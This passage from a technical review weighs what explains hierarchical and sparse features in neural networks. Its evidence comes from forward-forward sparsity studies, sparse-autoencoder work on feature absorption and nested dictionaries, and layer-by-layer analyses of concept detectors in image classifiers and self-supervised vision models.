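The middle method makes this a good experiment because it has the same objective as forward-forward training but uses backpropagation, as ordinary classification does. In the first two layers, its sparsity is similar to that of forward-forward training, so the sparsity comes from the objective and does not require layer-by-layer learning. Tang and colleagues cite the study when they suggest that local, brain-like learning rules are more likely to produce brain-like selectivity, but backpropagation is neither local nor brain-like, and it produced much the same sparsity.

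The last layer is an exception. Backpropagation on goodness left it denser than an untrained layer, so the objective alone does not make every layer sparse. The layer's sparsity also depends on how goodness is defined. When Tosato and colleagues replaced the root of the summed squares with a plain sum of activations, S in that layer rose from 0.13 to 0.44 on MNIST.

Changing the objective also meant changing other things. The networks trained on goodness had label pixels and negative examples, which the ordinary classifier did not. They also trained for longer, with 300 passes through MNIST for backpropagation on goodness and 80 for cross-entropy. The experiment shows that the combination produces sparsity, but not which part is responsible.

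### Groups of neurons for each class

Tosato and colleagues assigned a neuron to a class's "ensemble" if its average activation on images of that class was more than twice the average of the layer's other neurons. In the first forward-forward layer, the average ensemble contained 3.7% of the neurons (about 37) for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. The ten MNIST ensembles had no neurons in common.

On FashionMNIST, similar classes such as pullover, coat and shirt did share neurons. A neuron that responds to all three could be detecting upper-body garments, which would make it taxonomically more general than a pullover neuron. But these shared neurons were in the first layer, so any generality they have did not come from stacking layers.

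Ensembles appeared even for classes a network had never seen. Tosato and colleagues trained ten forward-forward networks on FashionMNIST, each with a different class left out, and every missing class activated its own ensemble at test time. The activations were weaker than for familiar classes, and in several cases the ensemble shared neurons with those of similar-looking classes.

The label pixels complicate the interpretation because, in the main analysis, every correctly labelled "3" has the same corner pixel lit, so a neuron could look like a detector of threes just by responding to that pixel. In a further test that avoids this problem, Tosato and colleagues removed the label pixels and trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of networks trained without one class. It recognised the omitted class 80% of the time on average with forward-forward networks and 88% with ordinary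 dense classifiers. The neurons evidently carry information about the clothes themselves, though those in the dense networks carry somewhat more.

In an appendix, Tosato and colleagues added a small penalty on total activation to ordinary classification. S in the first layer rose to 0.97 on MNIST, higher than in the forward-forward network, but every pair of digits now had overlapping ensembles, whether or not the digits look alike. Equal or greater sparsity therefore did not produce equally selective neurons. How a network becomes sparse and what its objective rewards both affect what its neurons respond to.

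The networks also silence their neurons in different ways. In the second forward-forward layer on MNIST, 69% of the weights were positive, which should excite neurons, but the bias (the constant added to each neuron's total) averaged −1.66 and kept most of the totals below zero. With backpropagation on goodness, the biases were close to zero, and the inhibition came from the incoming weights, which were mostly positive for some neurons and mostly negative for others. GCFF's published equations include no biases. If they are complete, GCFF cannot become sparse in the way these forward-forward networks did, though negative weights could still silence its neurons.

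### Why an update can make activity sparser

Yang (2023), in *A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm*, worked out when a single training update makes a layer's response to an image sparser. Let T be the sum of the activations and L the square root of the sum of their squares, so that R = T/L. For a small update, S rises exactly when

(change in T) / T < (change in L) / L

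Suppose an image activates two neurons at 3 and 1, and a similar image in the same batch activates both at 1. An update that lowers the goodness of the similar image also lowers the responses to the original one, say to 2.5 and 0.5. T falls by 25%, from 4 to 3, but L falls by only 19%, from 3.16 to 2.55, so S rises from 0.36 to 0.57. (The original image also contributes a term to the update, but this shrinks both activations in proportion and leaves S unchanged.) The weaker response loses a larger share of its strength and would reach zero with more such updates.

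Raising the similar image's goodness would do the reverse. Forward-forward training does both at once, so the net effect depends on the balance between them. Yang's main theorem gives the condition under which an example's activity becomes sparser, but it does not guarantee that examples meet that condition. In a test on MNIST, most updates made activity sparser for more than half of the examples, both positive and negative.

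Tosato and colleagues cite the theorem as an analytical demonstration that sparsity emerges, which overstates its scope. The theorem assumes an infinitely wide layer, a learning rate that shrinks as the width grows, inputs of equal length, and weights that are random and independent, as they are before training. It also covers only one layer and one update, so it cannot explain how sparsity should change with depth.

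Other measurements also show the effect. *A Contrastive Symmetric Forward-Forward Algorithm (SFFA) for Continual Learning Tasks* (Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and Garcia-Bringas, 2024) reports values of S between 0.84 and 0.92 for positive examples in ordinary forward-forward networks, and between 0.95 and 0.98 for negative ones. The paper's own variant scored higher, but it includes a rule that silences all but the most active neurons. Without the rule, many neurons specialised in the same class and activity spread across the layer. *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (Giannitrapani and Frezza, 2026) tests another form of enforced sparsity, in which only the strongest neurons count towards goodness. On two of three datasets, it performed no differently from the paper's own method, which rescales goodness instead.

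### Sparsity under ordinary losses

The ordinary classifiers in the three-way comparison were dense, but this is not true of ordinary training in general. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, explain how standard losses can produce sparsity without any penalty:

1. At the start of training the weights are random, so the network's output is noise.
2. Increasing an activation makes the noise larger on average, which raises the loss. Training therefore pushes activations down.
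3. After the first layer, a neuron's inputs come from ReLU and are never negative, so the way to push its total down is to make its weights more negative.
4. More totals fall below zero, and ReLU silences those neurons.

Shvetsov and colleagues found the same drift towards negative weights when they trained a network on random inputs with random targets, so the drift does not depend on structure in the data. In a fully connected ReLU network, 71% of the totals were negative, compared with 89% in a small language model. Only 44% were negative in an image network that recentres its activity around zero, which counteracts the drift.

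By contrast, the ordinary classifier that Tosato and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had an S of 0.16 in its last layer, which implies that at least 70% of the neurons were active on the average image. The two studies used different training settings. The classifier's low learning rate (0.0001) may partly explain its dense activity, since Shvetsov and colleagues found that higher learning rates increase the drift. A goodness objective is evidently one of several ways to produce sparse activity.

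Researchers have known about this kind of sparsity in transformers, the design behind current language models, for some years. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) tested whether labels cause it by replacing some labels in a large image collection with random ones. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* that the 2022 paper ruled out the alternatives and attributed the sparsity to training dynamics. They point out that earlier theories mostly cover one or two layers, a single update or unusual training methods. Their own account applies to deep networks and links sparsity to flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes barely affect the loss.

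Most large language models now use activation functions smoother than ReLU, so few of their activations are exactly zero. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) instead measured how many of the weakest activations they could set to zero while keeping 99% of a model's performance. They could generally set more to zero in larger models. But larger models tend to be both deeper and wider, so we cannot attribute this trend to depth.

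### Could sparsity explain GCFF's neurons?

GCFF's goodness objective could explain why its neurons are selective. Studies have repeatedly found sparse activity in networks with similar objectives, with neurons that favour particular classes. But none of these studies tested GCFF, which takes CLIP embeddings instead of pixels and has no label pixels in its input.

S would be easy to measure in GCFF, but routing by class raises it. In a wide layer with ten equal groups, S would be about 0.68 even if every neuron in the chosen group were equally active, and with 300 groups it would be 0.94. The informative figure is therefore S within a group. If that were high, a stronger test would be to retrain GCFF with a term that keeps activity dense and see whether the neurons stay selective.

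Sparsity does less to explain why features would be ordered by abstraction. Tosato and colleagues did not measure abstraction, but the number of ensembles a neuron belongs to roughly indicates how broadly it responds. On FashionMNIST, which has ten classes, the average neuron belonged to 0.5 ensembles in the first forward-forward layer and 1.8 in the second. The second layer was also broader on the other three datasets. This looks a little like growing generality, although a neuron that responds to two classes may be mixing unrelated things. With backpropagation on goodness, the average fell from 1.3 in the first layer to 0.8 in the second on FashionMNIST, and also fell on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Both methods used the same number of layers and the same kind of objective, so neither factor determined whether the average rose or fell.

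In the third layer of a forward-forward network trained on MNIST, a few neurons responded strongly but did not help to tell the digits apart. A neuron that responds broadly therefore does not necessarily represent an abstract feature.

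## Sparse dictionaries that build hierarchies within one layer

Forward-forward networks become sparse as a by-product of their training, but an older line of research aimed for sparsity directly. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) tested whether sparsity could explain the simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in cats. Their model had one layer and no labels. It described small patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns, and training penalised reconstruction errors and heavy use of the patterns. The patterns came to resemble short edges, each at a particular place, angle and scale. (Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focused on dictionaries with more patterns than a patch has pixels, which are now the usual kind.) So the edge detectors at the bottom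 of the standard hierarchy need neither depth nor labels, although a single layer of them is not yet a hierarchy.

Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009) trained a stack of several layers on unlabelled images in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*. The first layer learned edges, and higher layers learned parts of objects. But training also kept most neurons in every layer inactive, and pooling between layers added tolerance to position. Because the network combined depth, a sparsity penalty and a helpful architecture, we can't attribute the object parts to any one of them alone. One way to separate sparsity from depth is to look for a hierarchy within a single layer.

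### The sparse autoencoder objective

Let x be a layer's activity on some input. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* has K features with directions f_1 to f_K, which are the rows of the weight matrix M:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + … + c_K f_K

loss = |x − x̂|² + α(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_K)

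Here c_k is the activation of feature k, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, with a weight α that researchers choose. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. Many later SAEs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations, a rule known as TopK.

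Cunningham and colleagues gave a language model unfinished sentences like "Alice gave a snack to" and tried to change which name it would predict by editing its features. They could do this by changing relatively few features when the dictionary was trained with a sparsity penalty, but not when it was trained without one (α = 0).

The order of the features doesn't affect the loss, because exchanging two features only exchanges two terms in each sum. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, the first five features responded to parts of personal names, actions, words beginning with "w", the number 5, and legal terms. The list may contain both general and specific features, but nothing in it marks which are which.

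### How sparsity distorts a taxonomy

A lack of order would be a minor problem if all the general features were present. Unfortunately, a sparsity objective tends to damage them.

Suppose a network represents "dog" by a direction d and "retriever" by a perpendicular direction r, both of length 1. A photograph of a retriever produces the activity d + r, and a photograph of any other dog produces d, because the example leaves out the directions for other breeds. Retrievers appear in 2% of the images and other dogs in 8%. The SAE has two features and, like most later designs, uses separate weights to detect a feature and to reconstruct the activity.

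One solution keeps the two concepts separate, so both features are active on a retriever. In the other, the retriever feature includes the dog direction d, so its own direction becomes (d + r)/√2. The dog feature learns to detect d − r, which makes it inactive on retrievers.

| Image | Share of images | Separate: dog, retriever | Absorbed: dog, retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 2% | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
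| Other dog | 8% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| No dog | 90% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average total activation | | 0.120 | 0.108 |

Both solutions reconstruct every image perfectly, but the second's penalty is about 10% lower. Training therefore favours a "dog" feature that responds only to dogs other than retrievers.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and proved a general version. Let p_11 be the probability that both concepts are present, p_10 the probability that only the general one is, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. If the directions may have any length, the average total activation is

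p_11(2 − δ) + p_10

This falls steadily as δ rises, provided that the specific concept ever occurs. In the example it would fall from 0.12 to 0.10.

They also produced absorption in a small experiment with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. The researchers then made one concept occur only alongside another, and the SAE absorbed the general concept into the specific one but still recovered the other two perfectly. Absorption did not require strict nesting. Even when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature's activation dropped from 1 to 0.67 whenever both were present.

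Chanin and colleagues studied features for the first letters of words in the language model Gemma-2-2B, because it is easy to check whether a word starts with "s". One feature in an SAE for layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with "s" well, but it did not activate on "short". A separate feature for "short" activated instead, and it contained a component of the "starts with S" direction. Removing that component eliminated the feature's effect on the model's ability to name the letter. This absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs, but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

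A general feature can also disappear entirely, which is called feature splitting. If a larger dictionary has a feature for every breed, and each one includes the dog direction, a separate dog feature is no longer necessary. The breed features may all be easy to describe, so the average interpretability score could be high despite the loss.

These results suggest that sparsity alone is not enough to produce taxonomies. Sparsity helps produce features that people can describe, but when concepts are nested, it favours specific features at the expense of general ones.

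### Building in the levels

Several newer designs keep the sparsity and add a rule that protects general features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed an SAE named after Russian nesting dolls. It has to reconstruct the activity several times, first from a small group of features and then from larger groups that include the earlier ones:

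loss = |x − x̂(m_1)|² + |x − x̂(m_2)|² + … + |x − x̂(m_n)|²

Here x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m features. (The full loss has a further term that revives unused features, and sparsity comes from a penalty or from a variant of TopK.)

This discourages absorption. Suppose the first group contains the dog feature but not the retriever feature. If the dog feature is inactive on a retriever image, the first group reconstructs nothing, and the squared error is |d + r|² = 2. If it is active, the error is 1. Absorption now adds 0.02 to the average error and lowers the penalty by only about 0.012α, so it raises the total loss unless α is very large. The dog feature is also more likely to end up in the small first group, because it is useful for five times as many images as the retriever feature.

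Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data generated from a tree of concepts, in which a child concept could occur only with its parent. A standard SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered directions close to the true ones. They then applied both kinds of SAE to a small language model trained on children's stories. A standard SAE with 300 features had a feature for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a standard SAE with 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature and the one for female words no longer responded to it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had specific features for "Lily" and "Sue" but still had a general feature for female words without such gaps.

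Their largest test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features in five nested groups. With an average of 40 features active on each token (a word or piece of a word), the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE. It needed an average of one feature per first letter, while the standard SAE needed three. However, the Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction explained slightly less of the variance in the layer's activity (70% instead of 72%), and training took about 50% longer.

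A Matryoshka SAE sorts features into groups but does not link each specific feature to a general one. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds these links into the network. In its hierarchical SAE, each top-level feature has a small SAE that runs only when that feature is active and contributes one child feature at a time. The design follows earlier findings that language models represent "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a direction for what sets corgis apart from other dogs. A corgi feature under "dog" can be active only when the dog feature is, so it cannot fully absorb the dog feature.

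Muchane and colleagues trained the hierarchical SAE on a billion activity vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected while the model processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. The hierarchical SAE reconstructed the activity better than a standard SAE and showed less absorption. To look for needless duplicates, such as separate features for French and English full stops, they translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight most active features at the end of each version. The hierarchical SAE showed a consistent but modest improvement here too. English and French versions shared about 3.8 of the eight features, compared with 3.1 for the standard SAE, and French and Spanish versions shared 5.1, compared with 4.4.

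The evidence that the links are meaningful consists mostly of examples. A feature for question words has children for "what", "where" and "who", which is a proper taxonomy. But a feature for marriage has a child for divorce, and one for the San Francisco Bay Area has a child for Stanford. These children are related to their parents but are not kinds of them. The architecture ensures that a child is active only when its parent is, which does not make the child's concept a special case of the parent's.

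Researchers had usually accepted two features as parent and child if the parent was active nearly every time the child was. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show that unrelated features can pass this test. One feature with no clear meaning was active on about 20% of tokens, so it passed as the parent of many others. Another, for words such as "today" and "morning", was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it passed as the parent of a feature for those two words.

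They therefore added a second condition. For each child, they trained a simple classifier to find the direction in the layer's activity that best indicates the child's concept, and required both the parent's and the child's directions to align with it. This condition would not be enough by itself. A feature for prefixes such as "mon" and "poly" aligned with the direction for "Monday" even better than the time feature did, but it failed the first condition because it is not general enough to cover the child's uses.

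In a Tree SAE, each feature has at most one parent, and a child can be active only when its parent is. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the features down to each level have to reconstruct the activity without later levels. During training, the method periodically moves unused children to parents where they would be more useful.

Cao and colleagues compared several kinds of SAE on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, each with about 24,000 features. For each SAE, they sampled 100 parent features and counted a parent-child pair as valid if both features were among the five that aligned best with the child's concept. Tree SAEs had a substantially larger share of valid pairs than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs, and they roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they were not copies of one another.

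The comparison somewhat favours Tree SAEs because their training objective pushes parents to align with their children's concepts, and the test measures that same alignment. Tree SAEs kept their advantage when the researchers ignored the built-in tree and searched for pairs by the older method, but the objective and the test still overlap. Even with that overlap, some pairs in the built-in tree fail the second condition.

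### Is depth necessary for a taxonomy?

All these designs find both general and specific features in the activity of one layer, which confirms that a taxonomy does not have to span multiple layers. The levels of a Tree SAE all describe the same activity and are not layers of the network under study.

This does not show that a shallow network would have formed the same concepts. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B receives the output of the layers below it, and those layers may have been essential for producing a direction for female names or legal terms. The experiment with artificial data avoids this problem because Bussmann and colleagues generated the nested concepts themselves, without another network. An SAE with a single hidden layer recovered these concepts, so depth was not necessary there, and the taxonomy came from the structure of the data.

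But sparsity was not sufficient either, since the standard SAE was sparse and distorted the same tree. The SAE that succeeded also had nested groups. Such additions are causes of hierarchy, along with architecture and training objective, and they make the hierarchy much less of a discovery than the one Tang and colleagues claim for GCFF. Researchers decide in advance how many levels there will be and how many features each will hold, so the SAE will have that many levels whether or not the network's concepts do. For example, the four levels in Cao and colleagues' larger trees have 1,536, 3,072, 9,216 and 10,752 features.

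Nor do these experiments show that depth is unnecessary for the other two kinds of hierarchy, abstraction across layers and composition.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

A tree is hard to attribute to the network if another training run would have produced a different one. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that this can happen because many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activity, especially if they have more features than the activity has dimensions. One safeguard uses the "spark" of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2m, each activity has at most one representation that uses m or fewer features.

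Nested concepts easily break this condition. If a dictionary contains d, r and the merged direction (d + r)/√2, the three are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3 and the guarantee covers only representations with a single active feature. A retriever could then be represented by the first two features or by the third alone. The guarantee also applies only when the dictionary is already known, whereas an SAE has to learn it.

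*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an identifiable SAE as one that, given unlimited data, would learn approximately the same features in every training run, apart from their order and sign. Real SAEs can fall well short of this. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. Two SAEs for the language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two much larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had good descriptions, so a feature can be easy to interpret without being reproducible. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty in the loss were more consistent than those that used TopK.

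A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), is more reassuring. The researchers trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs, though most features reappeared either nearly every time or hardly ever. Removing the unstable ones had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to make up for their lower activity. As a group, the unstable features also covered much the same region of the activity space in each run, so the SAEs apparently divided a shared region in different ways.

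The stable features were often the more general ones, so the upper levels of a tree may be more reproducible than its leaves. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features, whose descriptions more often concerned phrases and broad groups of meanings. But both studies compared individual features, not the links between them. A direct test would be to train the same hierarchical SAE many times and count how often each parent–child pair returned. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training alone doesn't guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels.

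A separate worry is that features may not form a tree, because one feature can belong under several parents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first and found that many features broke down into combinations of others. In an example that Chanin and colleagues cite from related work, a feature for Einstein contained components for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". None of these is a special case of another, so Einstein belongs under all three. A design that allows only one parent per feature can place Einstein under only one of them, and which one may depend on what best lowers the loss. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing an SAE's size to suit the task, which is sensible for practical work but gives up on finding the network's own list of concepts.

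Inspecting the tree is a weak check, because people can usually think of some relation between two features, and even SAEs trained on untrained language models can yield plausible descriptions. Comparing the tree with an independent taxonomy, such as ImageNet's category tree, is a stricter test. Cao and colleagues' second condition partly addresses the weakness of inspection by using the layer's own activity to reject false parents. It can show that a link is consistent with the activity, but not that the link is the only reasonable one.

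### Adding depth to the dictionary

The usual explanation for the success of SAEs is that networks represent concepts as directions, with more concepts than neurons, and that a single sparse layer can separate these directions. If this were the whole explanation, one might expect extra non-linear layers in the SAE to mix the concepts and make its features harder to describe.

An informal experiment published on a web forum compared a standard SAE with two deeper ones on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The deeper SAEs had one or two dense layers on either side of the sparse layer. All three had 24,576 sparse features, of which 128 could be active at once. Language models described the features and scored the descriptions. Descriptions of the deeper SAEs' features scored at least as well as those for the standard SAE, and slightly better when the task was to judge whether a feature was active anywhere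 in a passage.

People may therefore find sparse features easy to describe whether or not those features match directions that the network uses. Sparsity would then explain why features are interpretable but would be a poor guide to how the network organises its concepts. Alternatively, the dense layers may only group related directions before the sparse layer and separate them afterwards. The comparison is also flawed because the deeper SAEs had many more features that were never active, which may have affected the scores of the rest.

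The experiment added layers while holding constant the number of sparse features and the number active at once, which is close to the comparison needed to test the effect of depth. The extra layers made little difference to interpretability. It is unknown whether they made the features more abstract, because the scores measured only how well the descriptions fit.

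## Image networks trained with labels, without labels and on random labels

A sparse autoencoder can only extract features that a network has already learned, and in an image classifier many of those may come from the labels. To test this, researchers can train networks with roughly the same architecture on real labels, no labels or random labels. If the features are still ordered by layer without real labels, then real labels were not necessary for that order.

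### Counting detectors by layer

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, counted the neurons that detected a concept, instead of inspecting each neuron's top images. They merged several image collections into one with 1,197 labelled concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each neuron (in a convolutional network, one filter applied at every position of the image), they found the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then measured the overlap between those places and each concept as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area, but the networks ranked in the same order at other thresholds.

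In AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. An extended version of the study, by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, gives counts for an AlexNet that learned to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. The counts cover neurons whose descriptions human raters had confirmed. (A further 21 neurons detected materials.)

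| Layer | Neurons | Confirmed | Colour | Texture | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colour detectors fall from 63% of the confirmed neurons in layer 1 to 6% in layer 5, while object detectors rise from 4% to 59%. This broadly fits the standard account, except that parts do not come before objects at any stage. Layer 3 already has 109 object detectors and only 13 part detectors, although objects may play the role of parts in a network that recognises scenes. The counts also do not measure abstraction directly. A neuron that responds to anything red ignores shape, size and identity, so "red" is arguably no less abstract than "dog".

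To compare training signals, both studies used AlexNet or close variants and looked only at the fifth layer. The network trained on scene labels had detectors for the largest number of concepts. Self-supervised networks, which learn from targets derived from the images or videos themselves, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. Which detectors these networks had depended heavily on the task. A network that learned to restore colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors. One that learned to predict the sounds accompanying an image had some object detectors, perhaps because people and cars make recognisable noises. Bau and colleagues also tested an untrained AlexNet but reported its count only in a chart.

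These comparisons show that the training signal affects what the fifth layer detects. They don't show whether it affects the order of the layers below. The networks also learned from different images.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that depth encourages more complex concepts, because in all four architectures they examined layer by layer, the higher layers had more detectors for objects and scenes. This shows an ordering within trained networks, but not that depth caused it. They also compared the last convolutional layers of different architectures, and deeper architectures tended to have detectors for more concepts there. But the architectures also differed in width. When the researchers tripled the width of AlexNet's fifth layer, from 256 to 768 neurons, that layer gained detectors for many more concepts without any layers being added to the network. Widening it further, to 2,048, added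 few, so width probably doesn't account for the whole difference between architectures. But we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference depth explains.

### What the architecture guarantees

Some of the ordering in these networks needs no training at all. A neuron's receptive field is the area of the image that can affect it, and in a convolutional network this area grows from layer to layer. Let r be the width of the receptive field in pixels and j the distance in pixels between neighbouring neurons, both starting at 1. A layer with filters of width k that move s positions at a time changes them as follows:

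r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) × j_(l−1)

j_l = s_l × j_(l−1)

VGG16, a common image classifier, has convolutional layers with k = 3 and s = 1. A pooling layer with k = 2 and s = 2 follows every two or three convolutional layers and keeps the largest of each four neighbouring activations.

| After | Receptive field (pixels) | Distance between neurons (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 1 |
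| Pooling 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Convolution 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Convolution 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Pooling 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Convolution 7 | 40 | 4 |
| Convolution 10 | 92 | 8 |
| Convolution 13 | 196 | 16 |

Pooling speeds up the growth of the receptive field because it doubles j, so each later filter spans twice as many pixels. Without pooling, 13 convolutions would give a receptive field only 27 pixels wide. Pooling also adds tolerance to shifts in position, much as Fukushima's C-cells did.

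The numbers in the table would be the same with real labels, random labels or no training, so later features are guaranteed to cover larger regions. Layer 2 is also guaranteed to have no dog detectors for photographs in which dogs are 100 pixels wide, because a neuron there receives only 5 pixels of that width.

But the architecture doesn't guarantee that layer 13 has them. If every filter in the network averaged its inputs, a neuron in layer 13 would respond to the brightness of a region up to 196 pixels wide. It would have a large receptive field and a good deal of tolerance to position, but it would not be semantic. So the architecture prevents early layers from detecting objects, but late layers detect them only if training teaches them to. A measure of abstraction based on tolerance to position could therefore rise with depth even in an untrained convolutional network.

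Vision transformers help separate the two effects. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, and its attention mechanism lets every patch draw on every other patch from the first layer, so there is no gradually widening window. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three such networks: one trained with labels, one with captions (CLIP) and one with neither (DINOv2). People annotated 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in total. The main text gives the breakdown for the label-trained network, where early features mostly represented colours, lines and other local patterns, and later ones represented objects and their parts. One feature in a middle layer responded to the foreheads of many different animals.

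Widening receptive fields are therefore not necessary for this ordering, although the architecture still affected the features. A feature for L-shaped corners, for example, responded only when the corner lined up with the grid of patches. The progression was also less tidy than in the standard account. In a blind test, raters found middle-layer features harder to interpret than those in early or late layers. Some middle-layer features represented things like vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects.

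### The order in which categories separate

In ResNet152, animals and objects form separate clusters in earlier layers than individual classes do. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues found this in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), using 90,000 photographs from 300 ImageNet classes. In each layer, they looked for clusters (regions densely packed with images) without using the labels. They also measured the share of each image's 30 nearest neighbours that belonged to its class.

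The raw pixels form two large clusters, roughly of light and dark photographs. By layer 34, the network has merged them into one. At layer 142, 97% of the images are in two large clusters, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of objects. These then break up quickly. Between layers 142 and 151, intermediate groups such as insects, birds, ships and buildings appear, and the share of an image's neighbours that belong to its class rises from 0.10 to about 0.7. The arrangement of classes in the output still reflects these earlier groupings, with mammals apart from other animals and similar breeds of dog close together.

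This is hierarchy in the taxonomic sense, running from general to specific. The training labels named only individual classes, not broader categories such as "animal", so the upper levels of the taxonomy did not come from labels for those levels. They most likely came from the images, because two breeds of dog look more like each other than either looks like a teapot.

How suddenly the classes emerge depends on the measure. In his thesis, Doimo also trained a linear classifier on each layer's activity, and accuracy rose almost steadily with depth. For telling animals from objects, it levelled off at around layer 124. Information about the classes apparently builds up gradually, and the images form separate clusters only near the end of the network.

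Doimo also examined an untrained ResNet152 as a null model. More than 85% of the images were in clusters of over 1,000 images, and the last layers had far fewer clusters than in the trained network. Without training, 152 layers were not enough to separate the classes. After only one pass through the training images, about 90% of an image's neighbours at the output were of the same broad kind (animal or object), compared with about half in a random arrangement.

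### Networks trained without labels

Doimo repeated the analysis on Image GPT, a transformer that learns without labels by predicting images pixel by pixel. The share of neighbours from the same class rose to 0.35 at layer 20, close to the 0.37 at the output of AlexNet, which learned the classes from labels. The share then fell to zero by the end of Image GPT. This decline makes sense because the last layers have to predict pixel colours, and the object's class is not directly relevant to that task.

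Image GPT forms semantic groups without labels, but its most semantic layer is in the middle, and the layers after it undo the grouping. This is hard to reconcile with any simple link between depth and abstraction. The position of the most semantic layer seems to depend on what the network has to output.

DINOv2 is different because its training objective concerns whole images and patches, not pixel colours. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on each of its 40 layers and compared the features with ImageNet's category tree. For each feature, they listed the classes that activate it and found the smallest category in the tree that contains them all. They then calculated two numbers:

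- Height is the average number of steps up the tree from those classes to the category. A higher number means a more general category.
- Coverage is the share of the category's classes that activate the feature.

At layer 24, most features responded either to one class or to many dissimilar ones. One exception responded to seven species of bird. Its coverage was 0.119, so the smallest category containing all seven must have had 59 classes. Layer 36 had 90 features that responded to more than one class and had a coverage of 1, including features for sharks and rays, whales, woodwind instruments and warships.

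So a network can form features for general categories without labels, and these features become more common with depth. (One sentence in the paper's discussion says that early layers align better with the tree, but the results show the opposite.) The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because ninety features are less than 1% of the dictionary, and small categories are the easiest to cover fully. ImageNet has only two classes of whale, so a feature that responds to both covers the whole category.

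Olson and colleagues studied only the class token, which the network uses to collect information about the whole image. In the early layers, this token contained almost no information about the image, too little for a linear classifier to be useful. The increase with depth therefore partly reflects when DINOv2 moves information into the class token. Early layers may have had taxonomic features in the image patches, which this analysis would miss.

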